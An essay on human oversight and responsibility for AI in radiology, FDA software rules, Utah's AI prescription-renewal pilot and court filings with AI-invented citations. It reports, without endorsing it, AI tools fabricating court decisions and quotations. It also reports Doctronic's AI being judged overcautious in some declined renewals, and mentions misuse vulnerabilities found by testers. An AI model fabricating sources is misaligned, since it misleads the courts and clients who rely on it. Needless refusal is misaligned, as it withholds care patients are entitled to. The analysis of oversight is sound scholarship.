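In MASAI a radiologist still judged every mammogram, so the AI only assisted with diagnosis. But it worked autonomously in triage, where its score alone determined whether a second radiologist would read the scan, except when a radiologist referred a case to a joint meeting. If the AI gives a low score to a scan with a faint tumour and the only radiologist misses it, the woman has lost a second reading that might have saved her. The radiologist may have been as careful as anyone could expect. Whoever adopted the triage rule accepted that risk on her behalf, and would now have good evidence that the rule finds more cancers overall.

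Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can inspect a marked area of an image in moments, but checking a diagnosis from a language model takes much the same reasoning as making one. (American medical-software rules also depend partly on whether a doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation.) Ease of checking cannot be the whole explanation, because the simulated system in the study by Dratsch and colleagues could show a heatmap on the mammogram, and the radiologists still followed its mistakes.

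A simpler difference is how often the AI was wrong. MASAI's radiologists used a system that worked properly, while the other researchers made theirs fail in 30 per cent of cases or more. The two kinds of evidence are compatible. MASAI shows how well radiologists and AI perform together under normal conditions, but not whether the radiologists would have noticed if the software had started to fail. The experiments with planted errors show what doctors do when an AI is wrong, but they don't measure how often such errors will occur.

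Having doctors read scans without seeing the AI's results protects their first opinion better than cognitive forcing does. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, an earlier Swedish-style alternative to triage in which two radiologists read each mammogram this way.

If the AI's risk score for a case passed a set threshold, the case went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had found it suspicious. Such a conference starts with the radiologists' original opinions on record. But Schlicker's participants each had to settle any disagreement with the AI alone, and could do so by dropping a correct answer that nobody else had seen.

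### Two standards for successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for calling human oversight successful: the human and the AI together must do better than the AI alone, or they must do no worse than the human alone. Participants in their study never met both standards at once. In the first block, they scored 81 per cent when the AI alone would have scored 90. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI alone but worse than people working without it.

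In the trials of language models, doctors using a model did at least as well as doctors without one, but worse than the model alone. The Pakistani doctors who used the model did far better than their unaided colleagues, yet the model alone beat those who used it by 11.5 points. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, against 76 per cent for the doctors who used it. In MASAI, radiologists using AI comfortably met the standard of matching pairs of unaided radiologists. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it did not test whether radiologists using AI do as well as the AI by itself.

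If doctors with an AI do worse than doctors without one, patients would be better off if the hospital switched it off. If the doctors do worse than the AI alone, their sign-off makes the results less accurate, and the hospital needs some other reason to keep requiring it. One possible reason is that patients want a person to answer for the decision, but it is odd to give them a person who makes errors more likely.

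A doctor and an AI working together can meet both standards even if the doctor catches few of the AI's errors. For example, an AI might get 90 of 100 cases right, and a doctor working alone might get 80. If the doctor reviews the AI's answers, corrects two of its ten errors and changes one correct answer to a wrong one, the pair gets 91 right. That is better than either alone, but eight of the AI's ten errors still reach patients. An institution that says its doctors protect patients from AI errors should measure how many of those errors they catch, as well as their overall accuracy.

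### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed

Doctors also have to consider what happens if they wrongly overrule an AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied this in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* and described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits against radiologists and decided whether each radiologist was liable. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

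Just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the account did not mention AI. The figure was 50 per cent when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75 per cent when the AI had found it. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Judging the radiologist more harshly in the last version makes some sense, because the AI's warning was a reason to look again. But the participants knew the warning was correct, whereas a radiologist who had dismissed many false alarms from the same system would have had less reason to believe it.

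Participants were more lenient when they were told about the AI's mistakes. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its "clear" results were wrong cut the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI "is magic and gets everything perfect" until they learn otherwise.

The same team then tested whether the order of work affects blame. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's answer already available, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist read it once before seeing the answer and again afterwards. The same precaution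 failed to improve accuracy in Marburg. It may have other benefits, but a hospital could adopt it and reduce its legal risk without making its patients safer.

The participants read short accounts of invented cases, whereas a real jury would hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI also misses the problem.

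If real juries behave similarly, radiologists have a strong incentive to agree with the AI. A radiologist who follows a false alarm usually subjects the patient to extra tests, but one who rejects a correct warning can lose a lawsuit. Baum and colleagues hoped that the prospect of blame would make people diligent, but it could make radiologists defer to the AI instead. A radiologist who doubts the AI's warning may order the scan or recall the patient anyway. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, notes that the patient then bears the anxiety and everyone shares the cost.

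NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's public health service, had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 article by Sokol, cited by Sánchez. Sokol advises doctors to write down why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, and not to accept one just because the system produced it.

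## American medical rules that separate advice from autonomous diagnosis

American law regulates some medical software lightly, on the assumption that a doctor can check its advice. Software that makes a diagnosis without a doctor gets closer scrutiny, and the maker of the best-known example says it accepts liability for the results. Utah is trying a shift from doctor-checked to more autonomous AI, in which doctors at first check every prescription the AI renews and later check only a sample.

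### The exemption for software a doctor can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including much of the software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, exempt software must meet all four of these criteria:

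1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support health professionals, or give them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose is to enable those professionals to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

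Under the criterion on images, an AI that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram is a device, even though a radiologist can inspect each mark quickly. Software that analyzes the radiologist's written report on the same mammogram can be exempt. The FDA considers all software that advises patients directly to be a device, but chooses not to enforce its rules against some of it.

The criterion on independent review matters most for responsibility because exempt software can reach hospitals without the FDA examining it, so the doctor may be the only outside check on its advice. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language what information the software uses, how they developed and tested it, and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show the patient information relevant to its recommendation and point out any that is missing.

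Two of the FDA's examples show that the exemption can depend on what a program discloses to the doctor. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank approved drugs for a particular patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and shows the warnings on each drug's label. The depression program does not provide the full reports or identify the best matches, so it is a device. Its maker could presumably qualify for the exemption by supplying both, without changing how the program ranks the drugs.

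The exemption depends on what the software is intended for, not on whether any doctor reads that material, so the software stays exempt even if a doctor accepts every suggestion within two seconds. The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether doctors can use the information. Such a test could show that doctors are able to review a recommendation, but not that they will do so at the end of a long shift. If they don't, the patient receives care based on advice that no doctor has reviewed, from software that the FDA has not reviewed. The maker can still say that it gave the doctor everything needed to catch the error.

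### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026. It reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but it shows which products the agency intends to pursue.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer doctors a list of options to avoid regulation as a device. When only one option made medical sense, a developer might have had to add poor alternatives. The FDA now says it will not enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Covington points out that the agency has not changed its reading of the statute. It still regards such software as a device, and a later commissioner could decide to enforce the rules.

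The FDA also doesn't define "clinically appropriate", so the developer will have to make that judgment first. A doctor who sees one answer has less reason to wonder about alternatives than one who sees five.

The FDA still does not exempt software for time-critical decisions from device regulation, but it now gives a better reason. In 2022 it did not count the software's output as a mere recommendation. In 2026 it says that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from routine information may therefore be exempt, while software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is not. A sepsis alarm is also regulated as a device, even if it uses only information from the patient's record.

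This reasoning applies to more than emergencies. A doctor can run out of time because the patient is deteriorating, or because an employer has sent 500 cases for that afternoon. The FDA looks at the urgency of the medical decision and, in its examples of exempt software, expects the doctor to have "sufficient time and training". Cigna's doctors faced no emergency, but by ProPublica's account they had no time to review anything. PxDx decided on payment, so these rules were not written with it in mind. A hospital can control how many cases each doctor gets, which the software's maker can hardly do, but the exemption puts no duty on the hospital.

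The FDA moved its discussion of automation bias to the section on independent review, although Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) lists it as removed. The agency says urgency makes the bias worse. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* calls this point controversial and objects that the FDA supports it with a single 2004 article published by an aerospace institute.

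Cooley is right that the citation is weak, but newer and more relevant evidence supports the FDA's concern. Doctors in the experiments with planted errors followed wrong advice even when they had time to examine the evidence. This finding also casts doubt on the FDA's remedy for automation bias, which is to give doctors time and information.

### A language model as adviser

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the new guidance as a step forward for AI, but Covington notes that it does not address medical chatbots for clinicians or prescription renewals written by AI. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA judges all software by whether a professional can understand the basis of its recommendation.

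Suppose a doctor gives a language model the notes and test results of a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. The model recommends apixaban, a drug that prevents clots, and cites a clinical guideline. The doctor can read the guideline, see whether the patient meets its criteria, check the patient's kidney function and decide whether to agree. But the doctor cannot reconstruct how the model arrived at apixaban, because the answer comes from a calculation with billions of numbers and the model's written explanation may not describe what produced it.

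The apixaban advice easily meets the criterion if "the basis" of a recommendation means the evidence that supports it, but no current language model can meet it if "the basis" means the process inside the software. The FDA's guidance contains some support for each reading. Most of what the FDA asks for concerns sources, data and clinical studies, which a doctor could check without knowing how the software works inside. However, the FDA faults one example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, partly for not showing "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A language model can list such variables on request, but the doctor cannot tell whether the list is accurate.

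The interpretation based on evidence seems more sensible. A doctor can't inspect a colleague's brain either, but can still judge the colleague's advice by looking at the patient and the literature. This only works when the advice is easy to check, though. If the model reads forty pages of notes and concludes that the patient needs no further tests, the doctor would have to read the same forty pages to find out whether it missed something, and that may well take up all the time the model saved.

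Under the FDA's current wording, a model that gives a diagnosis supported only by its own explanation would probably fail. A narrower product that matches patients to named guidelines, and shows which entries in the record led to each match, has a good case for passing. The FDA assesses software function by function, but this is difficult with a general chatbot, which can do both for the same doctor and has no fixed list of functions.

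### LumineticsCore: a diagnosis without a doctor

LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. Because it analyses images, it counts as a device no matter how clearly its results are explained. In April 2018 the FDA allowed its sale through the "de novo" route, for new kinds of device with no close predecessor on the market.

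Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes with a special camera, and the software analyzes the photographs. If they are too poor, it gives no result. If it finds more than mild retinopathy, it tells the clinic to refer the patient to an eye specialist; if not, it advises another test in 12 months. No doctor needs to interpret the photographs. Abramoff, Tobey and Char note in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* that only ophthalmologists and optometrists did this work before, and that the FDA's decision followed a preregistered clinical trial, whose plan the researchers had recorded in advance.

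The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. When the FDA announced its decision, it reported that the software had correctly identified 87.4 per cent of patients with more than mild retinopathy and 89.5 per cent of those without it. In an invented group of 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the condition, those rates would give:

| | Software refers the patient | Software advises a new test in a year |
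|---|---|---|
| 200 patients with the condition | 175 | 25 |
| 800 patients without it | 84 | 716 |

The 84 unnecessary referrals waste time and worry patients, but a specialist will examine those patients and correct the mistake. The 25 missed patients go home, and nobody is due to look at their retinas for another year. The software is therefore more autonomous when its result is negative, and no human reviews the missed cases, which are its more dangerous errors.

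These misses alone are not a reason to avoid the test, since many people with diabetes skip their eye examinations and a test that finds seven in eight cases is far better than none. But if one of the 25 people it misses loses some sight, the clinic cannot have been careless in reading the photographs, because it was never supposed to read them.

### What the maker's promise covers

Abramoff founded the company now called Digital Diagnostics, which makes LumineticsCore. In the article on the company's website, he and his colleagues define autonomous medical AI as systems that make clinical decisions without human oversight, "where the autonomous AI creator assumes medical liability". Under this definition, a system that made decisions without oversight but left the doctor liable for its errors would not count as autonomous.

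This is attractive because the maker designed the software, knows its error rate and can spread the cost of errors over all its customers. A family doctor has no way to check the reading and could easily become a moral crumple zone. The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest association of doctors, took a similar position in 2019, saying that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for misdiagnoses and system failures.

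But the definition doesn't fully settle what the promise covers. The promise most naturally covers a wrong reading of adequate photographs from a suitable patient. It is less likely to cover a clinic's errors, such as testing patients for whom the FDA did not clear the software or forgetting to tell a patient about a referral. A patient may also take "negative" to mean that their eyes are healthy, when the software only checks for one disease. If they skip a full examination and lose sight to glaucoma, the maker can reply that the software worked correctly.

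Even a clear misreading might not lead to payment. In a malpractice case, the patient normally has to show that the care fell below a professional standard. The FDA cleared LumineticsCore knowing that it missed about one case in eight, so the maker could accept liability in principle and still argue that an ordinary miss is not malpractice. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for every harmful miss. The company's phrase "assumes medical liability" could mean either kind of liability.

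No court seems to have tested the promise in a reported judgment, perhaps because the software rarely causes serious harm, patients don't find out that it missed something, or the company settles claims privately. A patient could sue the clinic as well as the maker, since the maker's promise to its customers does not bind the patient. The clinic would then have to rely on its contract with the maker to recover the money.

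### Assistive, augmentative and autonomous billing codes

The AMA also publishes the codes that American doctors use to bill. The 2025 edition includes the *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, which sorts software by the work it does for the doctor.

| Category | What the software does | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without analysing it or drawing conclusions | Interprets the output and reports on it |
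| Augmentative | Analyses or measures data to produce clinically meaningful output | Interprets the output and reports on it |
| Autonomous, Level I | Draws conclusions and offers options for diagnosis or treatment | Must act before anything happens |
| Autonomous, Level II | Draws conclusions and starts the process, with an alert and a chance to override | May have to act before anything happens |
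| Autonomous, Level III | Draws conclusions and starts treatment | Must step in to stop it |

The three levels of autonomy are useful because they describe what happens if the doctor does nothing. An inattentive doctor delays the patient's care at Level I but lets the machine's decision stand at Level III. A doctor who signs without reading can, without any change in the billing code, make a Level I system work almost like a Level III one.

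The boundaries between the categories are less clear. The AMA's example of assistive software estimates the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Under the taxonomy, assistive software does no analysis, but it is hard to see how software could estimate a risk without analysing the data. The 2025 text gives "likelihood of pathophysiology" as an example of a conclusion that autonomous software might reach, while an undated AMA table puts "likelihood of" in the assistive category. Under the 2025 text, a doctor must always interpret augmentative output, but the undated table lists this requirement as "conditional".

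Both versions use retinal imaging as their example of autonomy, and the undated table places it at Level I. That level fits a positive result, because a doctor must still arrange and carry out treatment, but it fits a negative result less well, because the patient goes home unless somebody objects.

The AMA's taxonomy exists for billing and does not assign liability. Its categories also differ from the FDA's. Level I software offers options that a doctor is free to reject, which resembles the advice that the FDA exempts. The AMA calls this software autonomous because it reaches its conclusion without a doctor's involvement, whereas the FDA considers whether a doctor can review that conclusion afterwards. A program that reads a patient's record overnight and leaves a well-documented list of treatments for the morning could be autonomous under the AMA's taxonomy and exempt under the FDA's rules.

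### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further than either body by letting an AI renew prescriptions. Its agreement with the company Doctronic created the first state-approved programme of its kind, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions. After the patient confirms their identity on Doctronic's website, the chatbot asks about their prescriptions and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it transfers the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. The system can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot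 start a new treatment or renew controlled substances.

In phase one of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah, a licensed doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. According to Healthesystems, this phase covers the first 250 patients, but another account puts it at the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10 per cent of cases in phase two and a random sample in phase three. The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its launch. It would plausibly move from Level I to Level III on the AMA's scale when doctors stop reviewing every renewal, without any change to the software.

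The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined, pointing out that a licensed doctor reviewed every refill. That is a fair defense of phase one but not of the later phases, which are meant to operate without that review. The American College of Physicians (2026) has since urged the board to press for continued oversight by doctors. At a June board meeting, a representative of the national federation of medical boards explained that the federation's guidance treats AI as a tool to assist clinicians and that it had no guidance for autonomous use (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

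The doctors in phase one may also lack the information they need to catch an error. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not recent blood tests, new diagnoses or a specialist's decision to stop a drug. A doctor who has only that database and the patient's answers to the chatbot could study a case for an hour and still not learn that the patient's kidneys had begun to fail. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that such information matters most for long-term illness, which the pilot is designed to treat.

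The office nevertheless decided not to require access to full records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a doctor, and record the reasons of any who refuse. Its main argument is that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. In many practices, a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah's pharmacists can already give emergency refills from the pharmacy's own records. Where a doctor would barely review a request, having software handle it instead may reduce safety very little. The office admits that it lacks precise data on how closely doctors review such requests, so the comparison rests partly on impression.

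Its other argument is that the list of drugs already excludes those that need routine laboratory tests. But the same memorandum weakens that argument by proposing such tests for several drugs still on the list. Patients taking apixaban, for example, would need a doctor's visit after about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list.

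### Early results from Utah

Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. When the AI declined to renew and passed the case on for clinical reasons, doctors agreed in 69 per cent of cases and thought it too cautious in the rest.

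These figures are encouraging, but Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that the data came from Doctronic's own doctors. The 97 per cent figure is also flawed because the second doctor saw only cases that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore raise the approval rate but not lower it, and nobody rechecked renewals that the first doctor had wrongly approved. Agreement is also a poor measure of accuracy if the doctors saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view, since some may have deferred to it.

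At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, and a first doctor would question about 65 of them. If Doctronic reviews a random 10 per cent of renewals in phase two, doctors will see only six or seven of those 65. Many of the questions may be trivial, and the state reports that the disagreements it has analysed carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". Sampling can show the company whether its error rate is rising, but it does little to protect patients whose cases are not reviewed.

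Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, given how often doctors found it overcautious. This would probably please patients, but it could let through more renewals that a doctor would have stopped. The agreement rates from phase one would then come from a more cautious system than the one working without full review.

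About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also says that outside testers had found vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, and that there was not yet robust evidence of benefit. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later slide deck for the medical board, says that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun.

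### Who pays for a wrong renewal

Doctronic reportedly has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, but an insurer normally pays only what the company owes, and Doctronic's terms of service tried to limit that. They stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected in May that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgment. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The state's slides for the medical board list changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among its improvements.

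The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) protects patients better than those terms did, because it preserves the right of anyone harmed by the AI to seek a legal remedy from the company. Doctronic must also protect the office and the state's licensing division from claims arising out of its work, so the state has permitted the experiment but left the company to pay for its mistakes.

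Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). In phase one, a doctor who approves a dangerous renewal could presumably still lose their licence. Once the AI renews prescriptions alone, an injured patient can sue the company and the state can end the agreement, but there may be no individual professional for the medical board to discipline.

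The FDA's position is also unsettled. Its guidance treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device, and prescription renewals without a doctor seem even further from the exemption for software that advises professionals. Doctronic's executives argue that their AI practises medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

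Utah has meanwhile widened the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new projects include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth.

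## Court filings signed by lawyers and drafted with AI

American judges rarely have Utah's difficulty in finding an individual to discipline, because a lawyer must sign every paper filed for a client and is responsible for its contents. Lawyers have still signed hundreds of filings that rely on court decisions or quotations an AI made up. They could have found most of these errors in minutes, so the cases show how well sign-off works when responsibility is clear and the signer can check the work.

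### What the signature certifies

In federal civil cases, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings*, a notice to lawyers from the Chambers of Magistrate Judge Jason A. Robertson, explains that anyone who presents a filing certifies that it is the product of reasonable inquiry. Factual claims must have evidence behind them, and legal arguments must rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it.

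Rule 11 requires a lawyer who signs a filing to make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", but not to guarantee that everything in it is right. Judges decide what was reasonable by asking what a competent lawyer would have done. Honestly believing that a filing is correct does not excuse a lawyer who never checked it. Under Rule 11, unlike under some philosophical accounts of blame, a lawyer is responsible if they could have learned the facts.

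A lawyer can delegate the research, the drafting and even the citation checks, but keeps the duty. The Supreme Court called it a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), and concluded that a judge could punish only the lawyer who signed, not the law firm. Since a 1993 amendment, a firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), Delaware's Court of Chancery wrote that a lawyer cannot meet the same duty under the state's rule by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". In Canada, Alberta's Court of Appeal similarly held a lawyer responsible for false citations in a document that an outside contractor had drafted, according to *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026).

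Rule 11 also limits punishment to what is needed to deter the lawyer, and others in the same position, from doing it again. So a judge can find that a lawyer broke the rule and still decide that no fine is necessary.

### Mata and Ayinde

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline in New York over an injury. Steven Schwartz, one of the passenger's lawyers, researched a brief with ChatGPT. Schwartz was not admitted to the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca had not read the decisions it cited. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that at least six of them did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two men at first stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

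In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He did not object to lawyers using AI, but he held that they must ensure their filings are accurate. He found bad faith mainly because, after the filing was challenged, the two lawyers avoided finding out the truth and misled the court.

In England, the High Court dealt with two such cases together in *Ayinde* (2025). In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent decisions and denied taking them from AI. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research and filed a document with 18 nonexistent decisions. The judges referred both lawyers to their regulators. They also said that written guidance was not enough, and that heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms must take practical measures to prevent misuse. In future cases, the court would ask whether they had.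 The ruling puts some responsibility on the people who decide how much time and training a signer gets, whereas *Mata* was mostly about the signer's own conduct.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

Less than a year later, training and written rules failed to prevent false citations at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in the United States. On 9 April 2026 the firm filed an emergency motion in the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, who represented Prince companies on the other side, found the false citations. Andrew Dietderich, the partner responsible for the motion, learned of the problem a week after the filing and wrote to the judge two days later.

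Sullivan & Cromwell's letter *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026) describes the safeguards that should have prevented the errors in the motion. The firm's lawyers had to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and the firm tracked completion. The training taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual required them to check every AI-generated citation independently. Whoever prepared the motion did not follow these rules, and the firm's ordinary citation review then missed the errors.

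According to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*, the firm's corrections listed around three dozen errors over three pages, ranging from wrong page numbers to passages that the cited decisions did not contain. Dietderich wrote that some seemed to come wholly or partly from manual mistakes. The citation review had missed those too, so it probably worked poorly even on text people had written.

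Several checks in a row are less safe when each person relies on the others. A reviewer who assumes that the drafter has followed the policy reads less carefully, and a partner who assumes that the reviewer has checked the citations may not open any of them. The checks then tend to fail together, and more errors get through than if they were independent. If three people each missed a fifth of the errors and their mistakes were unrelated, fewer than one error in a hundred would get past all of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). Dietderich did not explain why the review failed, but the motion was urgent, which probably made careful checking harder.

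Part of the motion asked the judge to act before the other side had notice. A judge who hears only one side depends more than usual on that side's citations, because no opponent is there to check them.

Dietderich promptly told the judge that he knew it was his duty to ensure the filing was accurate, adding, "I take responsibility for the failure to do so." He apologised to the court, and telephoned Boies Schiller to thank its lawyers and apologise to them. Baum and colleagues thought that April, the rejected job applicant, would want somebody to own up in this way. But Dietderich gave only a partial explanation, which did not say who had used the AI or, as *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* points out, which tool it was.

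Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that Boies Schiller had been in a similar position earlier in 2026, when its lawyers apologised for failing to catch false material that co-counsel at another firm had produced with AI. They caught their opponents' errors but had missed their co-counsel's, perhaps because lawyers read an opponent's brief looking for mistakes.

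### A brief that arrived at the last minute

Lawyers from other states usually need local counsel, a lawyer already admitted to the court who joins the case and often signs their filings. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware ruled on a brief that cited legal authorities AI had invented. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

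The lawyer's signature was useless as a check on the citations, but it helped a little in finding someone to answer for them, since the court could question a lawyer from its own bar. He now has a finding of misconduct against him, which may be enough to deter a lawyer whose living depends on his reputation in one courthouse.

Still, he knew before he signed that he had not had time to check. He could have refused or asked the court for another day, though either might have harmed the client or angered the lawyers who had hired him. Sterz and colleagues would count these as real options, however unattractive. He could also have insisted at the start of the case on seeing every draft a day early. If a late draft reduces the penalty for local counsel, neither he nor the out-of-state lawyers have much reason to change the timetable.

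Other federal courts have treated similar signatures differently. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who signed a set of filings had broken Rule 11 simply by signing them. It released one from further sanctions and punished the others according to their roles. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) fined only the lawyer who drafted the papers, although local counsel had also signed them and had sworn to remain responsible for the case.

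A judge in Mississippi was much stricter. In a dispute over legal fees between a lawyer and the city of Aberdeen, both sides filed papers with nonexistent citations. All four lawyers had signed them, according to FindLaw, though the two local lawyers had not drafted them. The judge accepted that one of the local lawyers had not acted in bad faith, but called the case "a prime example of the risk associated with serving as a rubberstamp". *Nonexistent case citations on both sides, rubberstamping by local counsel* reports that she removed both local lawyers from the case, fined them $1,000 each and referred them to the bar authorities.

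These courts agree that a lawyer who signs without checking breaks the rule, but they disagree about whether to punish that lawyer when someone else wrote the brief. The Mississippi approach gives local counsel a strong reason to demand drafts earlier, while the Delaware approach seems fairer to a lawyer who had little part in the error and admitted it.

### Judges who withdrew their own orders

Two federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out serious errors in them. An opinion by Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey in a shareholder lawsuit misquoted and misdescribed earlier decisions. An order by Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocking a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public education named people who were not parties to the case.

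Neals and Wingate both explained themselves in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who published them that October. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' rules. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. In both cases the document went out before the usual review.

Neither judge paid a fine, since Rule 11 binds lawyers and litigants but not judges. Yet a false statement in a judge's order can do more direct harm than one in a brief. A brief still has to persuade a judge, whereas Wingate's order stopped a state from enforcing its law as soon as he issued it. As in the Sullivan & Cromwell case, lawyers on the losing side caught the errors because they read the document closely after it hurt their client.

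Wingate has since required his staff to print every cited decision and attach it to the final draft. This is more useful than another reminder to be careful, because staff will notice a made-up decision when they can't find it to print.

### What Charlotin's database counts

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began building a database of court cases involving material made up by AI. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He includes a case when a court finds or implies that someone relied on such material, as well as some cases in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed.

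The total is not a count of punished lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases had grown quickly:

| Year | American cases involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

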